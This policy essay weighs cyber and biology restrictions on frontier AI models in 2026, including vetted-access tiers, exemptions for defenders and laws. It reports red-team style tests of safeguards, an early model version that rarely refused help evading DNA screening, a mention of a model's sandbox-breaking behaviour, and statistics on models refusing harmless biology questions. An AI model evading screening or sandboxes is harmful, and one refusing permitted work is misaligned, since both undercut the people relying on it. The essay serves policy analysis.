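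A virus that passes between people copies itself, so a single attack can become a pandemic. Malware can also spread by itself. In June 2017 Russian military hackers planted a program called NotPetya in Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, causing more than $10 billion in damage according to a White House assessment. The shipping company Maersk, one of the worst-hit victims, was able to reinstall about 45,000 computers in ten days, but deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed.

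Even when a possible harm is large, the expected harm can be small if the event is unlikely enough. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one. But in cyber security, models broke into several real organisations in 2026. Forecasters mostly put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic between 0.005% and 1%, and someone who believes the lowest figures could reasonably worry more about cyber attacks.

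However, a rule can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk of a pandemic only slightly. If an epidemic would kill ten million people, lowering its yearly probability by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 1,000 lives a year. Lowering it by 0.0001 percentage points would save an expected ten. The first premise is right about the size of the harm, but it justifies a strict rule only if models add noticeably to the probability.

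### How quickly help becomes protection

British government departments now fix known software weaknesses in about eight days, while a new vaccine usually takes years. So a vaccine team can probably go without a model for a month more easily than a security team can.

The slowness of biodefence postpones the harm from losing access to a model but doesn't necessarily reduce it. If a month without the model delays the design of a vaccine by a month, the finished vaccine may also arrive a month late, however long the trials take.

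A month's delay does little harm in biology, mainly because biological attacks are rare. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, the chance that a human-caused epidemic begins in any given month is about 0.025%, so the delay will probably not matter. Criminals attack computer networks all the time, and almost any month in which a serious flaw stays open will cost somebody money. However, natural outbreaks are more common than deliberate ones, so a late vaccine is more harmful than the 0.025% figure alone would imply. A restriction that lasted five years could also hold back many treatments at once.

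Some biological defence, such as DNA screening and outbreak detection, is also fast. The second premise therefore describes vaccines and drugs fairly well, but describes the rest of the field poorly.

### Who would need an exemption

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its main model that refuses fewer questions about dual-use biology, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Applicants for access must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who can log in. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

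Most such applicants are easy to recognise because they are universities, drug companies or health agencies. American laboratories that hold select agents are already on a federal register. Nobody keeps a similar register of the people who defend networks, who include consultants, volunteers and lone IT staff at small firms.

But biodefence also depends on county and veterinary laboratories, which may be the last to apply for a special model. In 2026, Anthropic's exemption for biologists also arrived later than the one for security teams. Cyber defenders got Mythos Preview in April. By September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company had enrolled only the first participants in its biology programme, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A vaccine team at Oxford therefore couldn't use the model, although the team was easy to identify.

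An exemption also adds some danger, since an approved scientist may misuse the model. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that evaluations of biological risk have covered trusted access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. These problems weaken the third premise but don't refute it. Biologists are easier to vet than network defenders, but someone still has to vet them, preferably before the restriction starts.

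### What attackers could use instead

The fourth premise is the weakest. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking in mid-2026, and there is evidence that the gap is even smaller in biology. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well.

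An attacker with some training can also use biological design tools, many of which are open source. On this evidence, people planning a biological attack have as much choice of tools as hackers do.

Two models with similar test scores can still differ in usefulness, and the difference may matter more in biology. A hacker who gets a faulty exploit from a weaker model can run it, see it fail and ask again within minutes. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks to discover that a step was wrong, and may never learn which one. Even the leading models often gave wrong advice in the Active Site laboratory trial. A slightly less reliable model could therefore be a much worse substitute for a leading one in biology than in hacking.

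That is an inference, and a laboratory comparison of open and closed models might prove it wrong. Until someone runs one, policymakers should assume that substitution is about equally easy in both fields.

### Control over materials

Governments can regulate the synthetic DNA, cell cultures and equipment that an attacker would need. Biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise" to new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security News Wire. Harvard's Belfer Center found that screening requirements were not binding on the whole private market.

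Both sides can use this premise. Supporters of model rules see screening as a second barrier behind those rules, while critics answer that restricting models adds little if screening works.

Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose that safeguards on models would stop 30 of every 100 attacks and screening would stop 80 (both numbers are invented). If the two work independently, safeguards prevent 30 attacks in a country without screening, but only six of the 20 that get past screening in a country that has it. Screening this effective cuts the benefit of safeguards by four fifths, while refusals hinder biologists as much as before.

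A rule against models helping attackers evade the screening is different, because it keeps the physical control working. Few people outside the screening companies and their testers have a legitimate need for such help, so an exemption for those two groups could cover nearly everyone who does.

Developers can also check for this weakness before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's latest flagship model that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all these requests, and released the model on 17 November. With the full safeguards on, every version had refused them all.

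### Why the strictest limits of 2026 concerned hacking

In practice, developers and the US government seemed to restrict models more for cyber risk than for biological risk. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The June export order was also about cyber capabilities. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, although it rated the model "High" for biological risk.

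One possible reason is that the evidence about hacking is more certain, because a tester can prove that an exploit works by running it. SecureBio argues that the threshold for danger was better defined in cyber security, whereas in biology danger is likely to increase gradually.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 in November show the difficulty. No team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but in one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second biological threshold. The newsletter writer thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wants the company to say what score would have counted as reaching it.

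OpenAI's ratings are consistent with this. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI rates it Critical, the top level, for cyber security and High, one level lower, for biology.

The evidence is mostly against another suggested reason, that safeguards can separate good uses from bad ones more cleanly in biology. When Fable 5 came out, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that later models still made many mistakes. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of hazardous questions but answered only 37% of harmless ones, though it answered 57% of the harmless ones a week later. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered nearly all the harmless questions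 but refused only about 80% of the hazardous ones.

Beneficial and harmful biology overlap partly in the science itself. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. In cyber security, the company drew a more practical line in September by letting Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits for them.

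Even so, crude safeguards may explain the wide releases, because a company can block too much biology and still lose few sales. Most customers never ask a model about virology, but the company would lose many more sales if its model often refused to work on code.

The April restriction was also meant to be temporary. Anthropic hoped to give defenders time to strengthen their systems, according to Fortune (2026). Its later actions fit that account. It released Fable 5 to the public two months after the restriction and relaxed its cyber safeguards further in September.

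Politics probably mattered too. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* notes that Washington's tougher line came soon after its public quarrel with Anthropic over military use of Claude. It reports concern that officials could use export controls to discipline companies as well as to improve safety. Politics may help explain why the June order hit a single company so abruptly, but it can't explain the April decision, which Anthropic made itself.

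Clearer evidence and the wish for a head start best explain the events. By November, the contrast between the two fields had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the public gets with safeguards in both fields, while organisations in either field can apply for a less restricted version. Companies made these choices, so they show what developers thought prudent but don't settle how far a law should go.

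### Further, sooner and for longer

A rule can be stricter because it imposes a more restrictive measure, starts sooner or lasts longer. In 2026 the cyber limits started sooner, but biology could still warrant the more restrictive measure.

| | Cyber security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| How far | Required safeguards against writing exploits, and restricted release of the ability to run whole attacks | Restricted release of specialised help with dangerous pathogens |
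| How soon | When tests show that a model can carry out attacks | On weaker evidence, provided the rule is narrow |
| How long | A few months, or until attackers have an equivalent | Possibly years, with regular reviews, but no longer than attackers lack an equivalent |

The biological column covers a small part of biology. The premises don't justify stopping a student from asking about proteins or an epidemiologist from modelling an outbreak. They also don't justify banning the model, because a ban would take it away from vaccine teams too.

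A government should act on weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, because proof may come only after people have started dying. As a result, more rules will restrict skills that turn out to be harmless. Such mistakes are acceptable in a rule about a few dangerous pathogens, but not in one about all virology.

The slow pace of biodefence is a weaker reason for a longer restriction than it seems. Suppose a vaccine takes five years on average and attackers need one year on average to find a substitute for the restricted model. Commey's race formula then gives the vaccine team only a 17% chance of finishing first, even if the restriction never ends. A screening company that needs three months to update its software has an 80% chance. Waiting for vaccines therefore can't justify most long restrictions. They have to stop enough attacks each year to outweigh their drawbacks, and they will stop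 few once a good open-weight substitute exists.

### Hard cases

GPT-6 Astra is strong in both biology and cyber, so if a government applied the biological limit to the whole model, security teams would lose it because of a danger unrelated to their work. The provider of a hosted model can restrict the two fields separately. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and the ordinary Astra refused 29.2%, although both have the same underlying parameters. Fable 5.2 sends blocked cyber questions to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology questions to Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Rules for hosted models should therefore cover specific skills rather than whole models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets all its skills, so a government that wanted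 to withhold the biological ones would have to stop the release, and cyber defenders would lose access too.

In an outbreak, hundreds of scientists who do not normally study dangerous viruses might need help that the restrictions block, all in the same week, when the staff who approve applications can handle only a few. In the earlier invented biology example, restricted release was worth 34 and required safeguards 17.6. Suppose the outbreak makes defensive use ten times as valuable and the queue cuts the share of blocked value that the exemption restores from 80% to 40%. Restricted release is then worth −24 and required safeguards 6. Restricted release would still be worth more only if the exemption restored over 77.5% of the blocked value. Restricted release in biology is therefore sound only if the government can widen access within days, as the 2002 pathogen law allowed for laboratories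 in a public health emergency.

The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, judges that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A well-funded programme can get round a rule on AI models. If such states accounted for nearly all the danger, a strict rule in biology would prevent little harm and would hinder the people developing vaccines against those weapons.

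Some states are less well equipped. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. A poorer programme may depend on hosted models, so limits on those models could at least slow it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also finds that abilities once confined to state programmes are increasingly available to others. Rules on models can prevent more of the danger when more of it comes from small groups.

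A four-person firm that looks after a hospital's network would have had little chance of getting Mythos Preview in April, when the first recipients included Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Lack of access could matter, because a security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

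By November the contractor had another way to get access to Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that business customers could use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs, without joining the verification programme. This limits what the model is used for rather than who uses it, which suits a field where defenders are hard to list. But it does little for hospital equipment whose code only the manufacturer can see, and scanning code is not the same as stopping an intruder at night. Firms like the contractor are a good reason to stop at a lower step of regulation for most cyber skills.

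A cyberattack on an industrial plant could kill thousands of people, as a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, did in 1984. Mythos completed two simulated attacks for the AI Security Institute, one of them against industrial controls, according to R&D World. GPT-5.5 could not complete the attack on industrial controls.

A real plant has mechanical safety valves and staff who can shut it down, so success in the simulation is weak evidence that a model could cause a disaster. The damage also wouldn't spread from person to person. Still, much of the argument for strictness in biology applies here. The harm would be irreversible, and the defenders who need to rehearse such attacks are easy to identify, since they are mostly plant operators, equipment makers and a few specialist firms. This skill should probably be regulated as strictly as help with dangerous viruses. That makes it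 an exception to the general ranking, which suggests that a law should set limits for each skill separately.

### When the ranking would reverse

Several developments would weaken the case for going further in biology:

- An open-weight model gives as much practical help with dangerous pathogens as the best closed model, while China's export rules keep strong hacking models off the internet.
- Nearly every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders, and so do the benchtop machines that make it.
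- Vaccine makers learn to test and produce a new vaccine within weeks, so that losing a model for a month costs far more protection.
- Cyber defenders get quick and reliable verification, while access for biologists remains slow or limited to one country.
- Models become able to damage power or water systems that operators cannot repair for years.

One of these changes alone might make the rules for cyber and biology equally strict. In the invented example, a good enough exemption moves cyber security to restricted release, the same rule as biology. Biology drops to required safeguards only if about 95% of attackers can use a substitute. Cyber would end up with the stricter rule only if both changes happened.

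## Exemptions and graded access for defenders

A rule can bar most users from a model but exempt defenders. The exemption can cover specific users, such as a hospital's security team, or specific tasks, such as studying malware. It can also give defenders the model's results without access to the model itself, for instance through a product that scans a customer's code and returns only a list of patches. In the formula for the trade-off, x is the share of blocked defensive value that such an exemption restores.

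Most of the exemptions that defenders used in 2026 came from companies, not laws. Developers offered graded access, which means giving verified users more capable or less restricted versions of a model than the public gets. Graded access intended to put defenders ahead of attackers is called differential access.

### Promote, manage or deny

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank IAPS, gives developers three ways to release a model with cyber skills:

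- **Promote access.** The developer releases the model widely and helps defenders adopt it, for example with subsidies. This suits modest abilities, especially those that open-weight models already have.
- **Manage access.** The developer vets users and sorts them into tiers. A major software supplier might get the model with almost no safeguards, a smaller security firm a version that writes test exploits but does not plan attacks, and everyone else the ordinary version.
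- **Deny by default.** Only a few selected defenders get the model. This is for a model that would give criminals the skills of a state, or that finds and exploits flaws too fast for the usual process of reporting and fixing them.

To choose among them, a developer first tests the model's cyber skills in several areas. It rates each area from 0 to 6, on a scale based on one from Britain's AI Security Institute. Level 3 matches a professional with three to ten years' experience, and level 6 matches a well-resourced state. The highest rating counts, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5 overall.

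The developer then sets a goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source code, and looks for defenders who can achieve it. It judges them by how much society depends on them and how safely they can use the model. A town depends heavily on its water company, but the company may have nobody who can run such a tool securely, so it might do better to get help from a service provider with full access. The developer chooses an approach only after comparing the model with the available defenders.

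Using the highest rating is cautious but crude, because a model that writes excellent exploits but is only fair at reading security logs would be off limits for both jobs. The framework lets a developer lower the rating by adding safeguards, and developers did much the same in 2026 when they blocked exploit writing but allowed routine security work. Anthropic's handling of Mythos also moved along the framework's scale, from close to deny by default in April to managed access by October.

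The framework warns that strict limits can create an "offensive overhang". If a hostile state steals the model or builds its own, defenders who never had access will first encounter its abilities in an attack.

### Vetted access in cyber security

OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It checks the user because the wording of a request seldom shows what the user intends (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

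By August, OpenAI was offering vetted access in two tiers through its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training still makes it refuse some requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

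One request that OpenAI published was for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A professional tester could use the tool to show a client what a thief could steal, but a thief could also use it unchanged, so nearly all the protection at this tier comes from vetting and monitoring.

Earlier versions worked less well for approved users. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and researchers in the programme complained of persistent refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had the same problem with other companies' models.

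A high completion rate does not guarantee a high x, because the programme helps only the defenders it admits. If those defenders do half of the work a rule would otherwise block, and the model completes 95% of their requests, x is only about 0.48. In the invented cyber example, restricted release beat required safeguards only when x was above 0.625. To pass that threshold with a 95% completion rate, the programme would have to admit the defenders who do about two thirds of the blocked work.

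Anthropic started with a list of chosen partners and later opened applications. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that the project began with about 50 organisations and in June added about 150, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered vetted teams reduced safeguards on weaker models. According to Rediff, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, called Glasswing an "initial effort" in December and described the verification programme as a better approach.

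The table compares the tiers, using OpenAI's descriptions and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Identity and security checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, legal declarations, hardware security keys for individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, finding flaws, checking patches |
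| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations doing advanced research or testing | As for Blue | Specialised models that develop and confirm exploits |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, or business registration for organisations; secure login | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Evidence of testing work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
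| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations authorised to test critical systems, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |

Both companies monitor how approved users work with the models. Anthropic also keeps these users' data to investigate misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data at every tier.

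Anthropic tested how much its access tiers differ by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack scenarios, with five attempts at each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access therefore withholds most of the ability to run whole attacks, the cyber skill with the strongest case for a strict limit. The test does not measure how often Defense Access interrupts someone analysing malware.

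A four-person firm that looks after a hospital's network can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The firm needs a separate approval, which takes about a week, to work for clients, and its own staff must run the model and review anything they give the hospital. For Red Team Access, a small firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show a recent report or client reference. Those requirements are reasonable for a professional testing company but could exclude a good generalist.

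In an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but that is too long for a team in the middle of an attack, so organisations should apply before they need access.

### Results without the model

Defenders who only need patches can get them through a security product that does not let them prompt the model. Claude Security works this way, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to build Mythos into other companies' security products too. Each product runs the model in the background for one defined task, so the customer sees a suggested fix or an alert but cannot ask for an exploit.

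Such products restore only the tasks that somebody has already built into them. A team investigating an unfamiliar intrusion still needs direct access.

### Vetted access in biology

OpenAI offers biologists several overlapping routes to its models. It has offered GPT-Rosalind to selected business customers since April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), and sponsors access for teams that build biodefence tools. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives some institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the programme that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

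OpenAI has published terms for a fourth route, which is for organisations that want to use its main models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. Approved uses can include vaccines, diagnostics, public health work and biosecurity. The organisation must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee them, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access.

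The cyber programmes check for security skills and permission to test a system, and they accept some people who work alone. The biology route checks the institution and its insiders. This makes sense because most work on dangerous pathogens happens in institutions, and a scientist with a genuine job can pass any identity check. However, a qualified biologist without an employer cannot get access.

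It is harder to tell how much access these programmes restore. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused fewer questions than the ordinary version on the test of hazardous biological knowledge mentioned earlier, which suggests that approved users would get answers to about two thirds of the questions that the ordinary version blocks. But a vaccine team may ask different questions from those on the test, and it gets no benefit while it waits for approval. Anthropic's programme for biologists is newer and had barely started by September.

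### What the laws exempt

The main American measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It asks developers to let the US government examine frontier models before release. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the National Security Agency (NSA) defines which models the order covers, and officials get about four weeks with each one. Because participation is voluntary, the order is a mild form of required testing, the second step of the ladder.

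In practice it could reach the fourth step, restricted release. Leicht expects officials who see something worrying to slow their tests until the developer agrees to wait. He also says the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing when it wanted to, which would mean officials already had some say over a private exemption.

The administration then wrote a framework for carrying out the order but did not publish it, so defenders cannot plan around any exemption it contains. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

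The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" makes the exemption narrow. A developer that sells a general model to banks and hospitals keeps its duties under the Act even if an army also uses the model. Most AI systems for civilian cyber security and public health are not exempt.

Those civilian defenders lose little under the Act as it stands. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, which puts it on the first three steps of the ladder. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safety measure, so a programme like Daybreak can help a developer comply. However, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If it did, a hospital's access would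 depend on how officials worded the order.

The exclusion frees some systems from the Act's duties, but it does not oblige a company to supply them, even to armies.

California's 2025 frontier-model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

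| Measure | Step on the ladder | Provision for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Testing, voluntary on paper; possibly restricted release in practice | Early access for the US government |
| EU AI Act | Reporting, testing and safeguards; the Commission can restrict a model | Exclusion for purely military, defence and national security systems |
| California's SB 53 | Reporting, plus whatever the developer's own framework promises | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
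| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly reporting | Little need for one, since the law leaves models on the market |

Most of these laws don't reach the third step of the ladder, or barely reach it, so they provide little evidence of whether a legal exemption for defenders works. The June export order went much further but had no exemption for private defenders or allies.

### No duty to supply

Permission to use a model doesn't help defenders unless a developer provides the model. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cyber access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Developers need these powers because they may have to shut down a stolen account within minutes, but a vaccine team could lose access just as quickly.

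In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that the White House negotiate access agreements with developers. These would cover current and future models and extend to federal agencies, contractors and important private operators. A good agreement would let the developer suspend a suspicious account at once, but require several months' notice before it closed a programme for ordinary business reasons.

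An agreement with a company cannot override a government order, so a rule that restricts a model needs its own clause letting existing defenders keep using it while officials review their cases. Some governments might prefer to require companies by law to supply defenders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the danger of a broad duty, which could force a company to serve uses it objects to. A duty limited to named tasks, such as repairing software or developing vaccines, would avoid much of that conflict.

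### Defenders outside government

An exemption for officials leaves out the companies that run most banks, power stations and hospitals. AI companies' access programmes can leave out government agencies. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt found that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved than technology firms in the early programmes. The Glasswing programme also did not cover software that agencies had written for themselves, which only the government can repair.

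Cost also excludes some defenders. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want agreements to include cheaper models as well as the best ones. This is sensible because near-frontier models scan code about as well as the best models do.

In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for water companies, electricity grids, local governments, small banks and open-source projects. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). An earlier and much smaller offer, made after attacks on American water systems, helped utilities to develop and test patches without interrupting the water supply. That is encouraging, but six months of credit does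 not pay for permanent staff, and a utility that builds its defences around a free service may struggle once it has to pay for it.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests a service for such organisations, in which a government or developer would keep a very capable model to itself and use it to test their systems for them. A water company, for example, would need neither an account nor an expert to run the model, but it would still need help to fix any weaknesses the testers found.

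### Theft and misuse

Each new member gives attackers another organisation to break into. If each member independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of an account, a programme with 200 members would have about an 18% annual chance of at least one loss. With 2,000 members, roughly Daybreak's size in September, the chance would be about 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but a large programme should expect a breach at some point. In June, a China-linked group was reported to have gained access to Mythos.

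A stolen account is much less harmful than a stolen model. The developer can see what the thief does and close the account, whereas someone with a copy of the parameters can keep it for ever. Good monitoring can therefore make a fairly large access programme safe enough.

Developers also try to make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace the digital keys their software uses at least every seven days, and it planned to stop accepting long-lived keys from 15 December. Weaker defenders find such rules hardest to follow, which works against the aim of reaching them. Products that give customers results without access to the model ease this conflict, because the customer has no powerful account to steal.

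### Allies

Anthropic reviews every application for its highest access tier with the US government, so a British team that tests the national power grid might need US approval as well as its own government's. Access at the lower tiers is less exposed to US decisions, but the withdrawal of British testing access in September showed that an informal request can be enough to interrupt it.

Cuéllar told the December conference that countries need confidence that nobody will switch off their access. A company can promise this only within the limits of its own government's policy, so the US government has to be part of the remedy. Publishing the rules on foreign governments' access would be a start. Allies could also agree to accept each other's vetting, so that a team the British authorities had cleared would not need a second review in the United States.

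Access for biodefence has been somewhat more open than access for cyber defence. OpenAI accepts applications to its biodefence programme from qualified teams anywhere in the world, and says it is extending access to allied governments. An export order could still close the programme to foreign teams and governments.

### Who decides

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview before it opened applications. A large company can do this more easily than a volunteer can. Starting with firms like Microsoft and Apple made sense because one repair to their software protects millions of people. But it also gave those firms an advantage over smaller competitors, and a developer can be tempted to favour its best customers.

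Anthropic has since published its criteria and target response times, which leaves less room for lobbying, but it still judges its own mistakes. An outside body that could hear appeals within a few days would be a useful check if its staff understood the work.

Moving the decisions to government would not necessarily make them fairer. Leicht worries that intelligence agencies will classify the important information and then argue that only they are qualified to decide. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass at least a minimal law, independent evaluators to build expertise outside government, and whistleblowers to be protected. His essay is largely a prediction, but the unpublished framework is already an example of the secrecy he fears.

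These checks take time, and a slow appeal is little use to a defender under attack. Developers should keep making the quick decisions because they can see how people use their models. Government and outside reviewers are better placed to set the criteria and examine refusals afterwards.

### The most important limit in each field

In cyber security, the biggest weakness is the number of private defenders left out. Daybreak has approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, a lot for a new programme, but the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. Attackers can choose the targets with the weakest defences, so reaching organisations without access will help more than reducing refusals for those that already have it. They would be reached mostly through service providers and products that don't need a specialist to run them.

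The lack of a duty to supply matters more in biology than in cyber. Biology has fewer defenders and most are easier to identify, but they depend on a handful of recent programmes that a company or the US government can close. Vaccine projects may last for years, so biologists most need long notice periods before a programme closes. They also need a standing arrangement that admits more public health teams in an emergency, because an outbreak can multiply the demand for access within a week. Both have to be in place before a government makes restricted release compulsory.

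## How policymakers can locate the balance

A ministry that wants to restrict an AI skill should write the exemption for defenders before the restriction takes effect. The June 2026 export order had no exemption for private defenders, and parts of the US government's own network security teams lost access to a model as a result. A small group of officials could avoid such mistakes by working through six tasks for each proposed rule.

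1. Name the capability and the attacker. "Hacking" is too broad to regulate sensibly, and "a terrorist" could be a lone novice or a trained team.
2. Measure the uplift over the best substitute that this attacker could get, including open-weight models without their safeguards.
3. List the defensive tasks that need the capability, and who does them.
4. Find the lowest step on the ladder that stops most of the harm a rule can stop. Go higher only if the next step would prevent more additional harm than the defence it would cost.
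5. Write the exemption and test it with real defenders.
6. Set a review date, and say in advance what evidence would tighten or relax the rule.

A description of what a model can do will usually stay useful longer than a limit on its size or cost. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for more powerful AI, points out that this limit would have been almost obsolete within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system.

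### A cyber proposal: limiting whole attacks

Suppose a ministry proposes that only vetted users may have a hosted model that can run a whole cyberattack by itself.

OpenAI's published definition of a "Critical" cyber model is a good starting point for naming the capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either independently find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The ministry should use only the part about attacks, because software maintainers need help finding flaws. The ministry has in mind a criminal group of moderate skill, since a state's hackers would probably find a substitute for the model.

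To measure uplift, the ministry could hire testers with roughly the skills of a criminal group and have them attack a copy of a hospital's network. One team would use the hosted model, another the best open-weight model with its safeguards removed, and a third ordinary hacking tools. If the first team breaks in eight times out of ten, the second six times and the third once, the hosted model's uplift over the open-weight model is two extra break-ins in ten attempts. Comparing it with ordinary tools would give seven, but that overstates the uplift because criminals who lost the hosted model would switch to the open-weight one.

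Most defensive work, such as scanning code, writing patches and checking repairs, does not require a complete attack. Murray notes in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks* that a model that exploits flaws automatically can confirm that a patch works, but a defender needs only one exploit for that. Those who need to rehearse a complete attack are mostly red teams at banks, government agencies and industrial plants, and firms that test other organisations' defences. Officials should also ask what each defender could achieve without the model. Murray compares buying AI before fixing the basics to "deploying a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door". A water company that has not installed last year's patches loses little if it cannot rehearse a sophisticated attack.

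Reporting duties and required testing would inform the ministry but leave the skill available to buyers. Required safeguards would stop many criminals if bypassing them took days of expert work. But if every version of the model had to refuse, red teams would lose the skill too. Policymakers can avoid this by letting vetted users have a version that does not refuse, which amounts to restricted release of one skill. Prohibiting the skill for vetted red teams as well would prevent few further attacks, because they rarely commit any.

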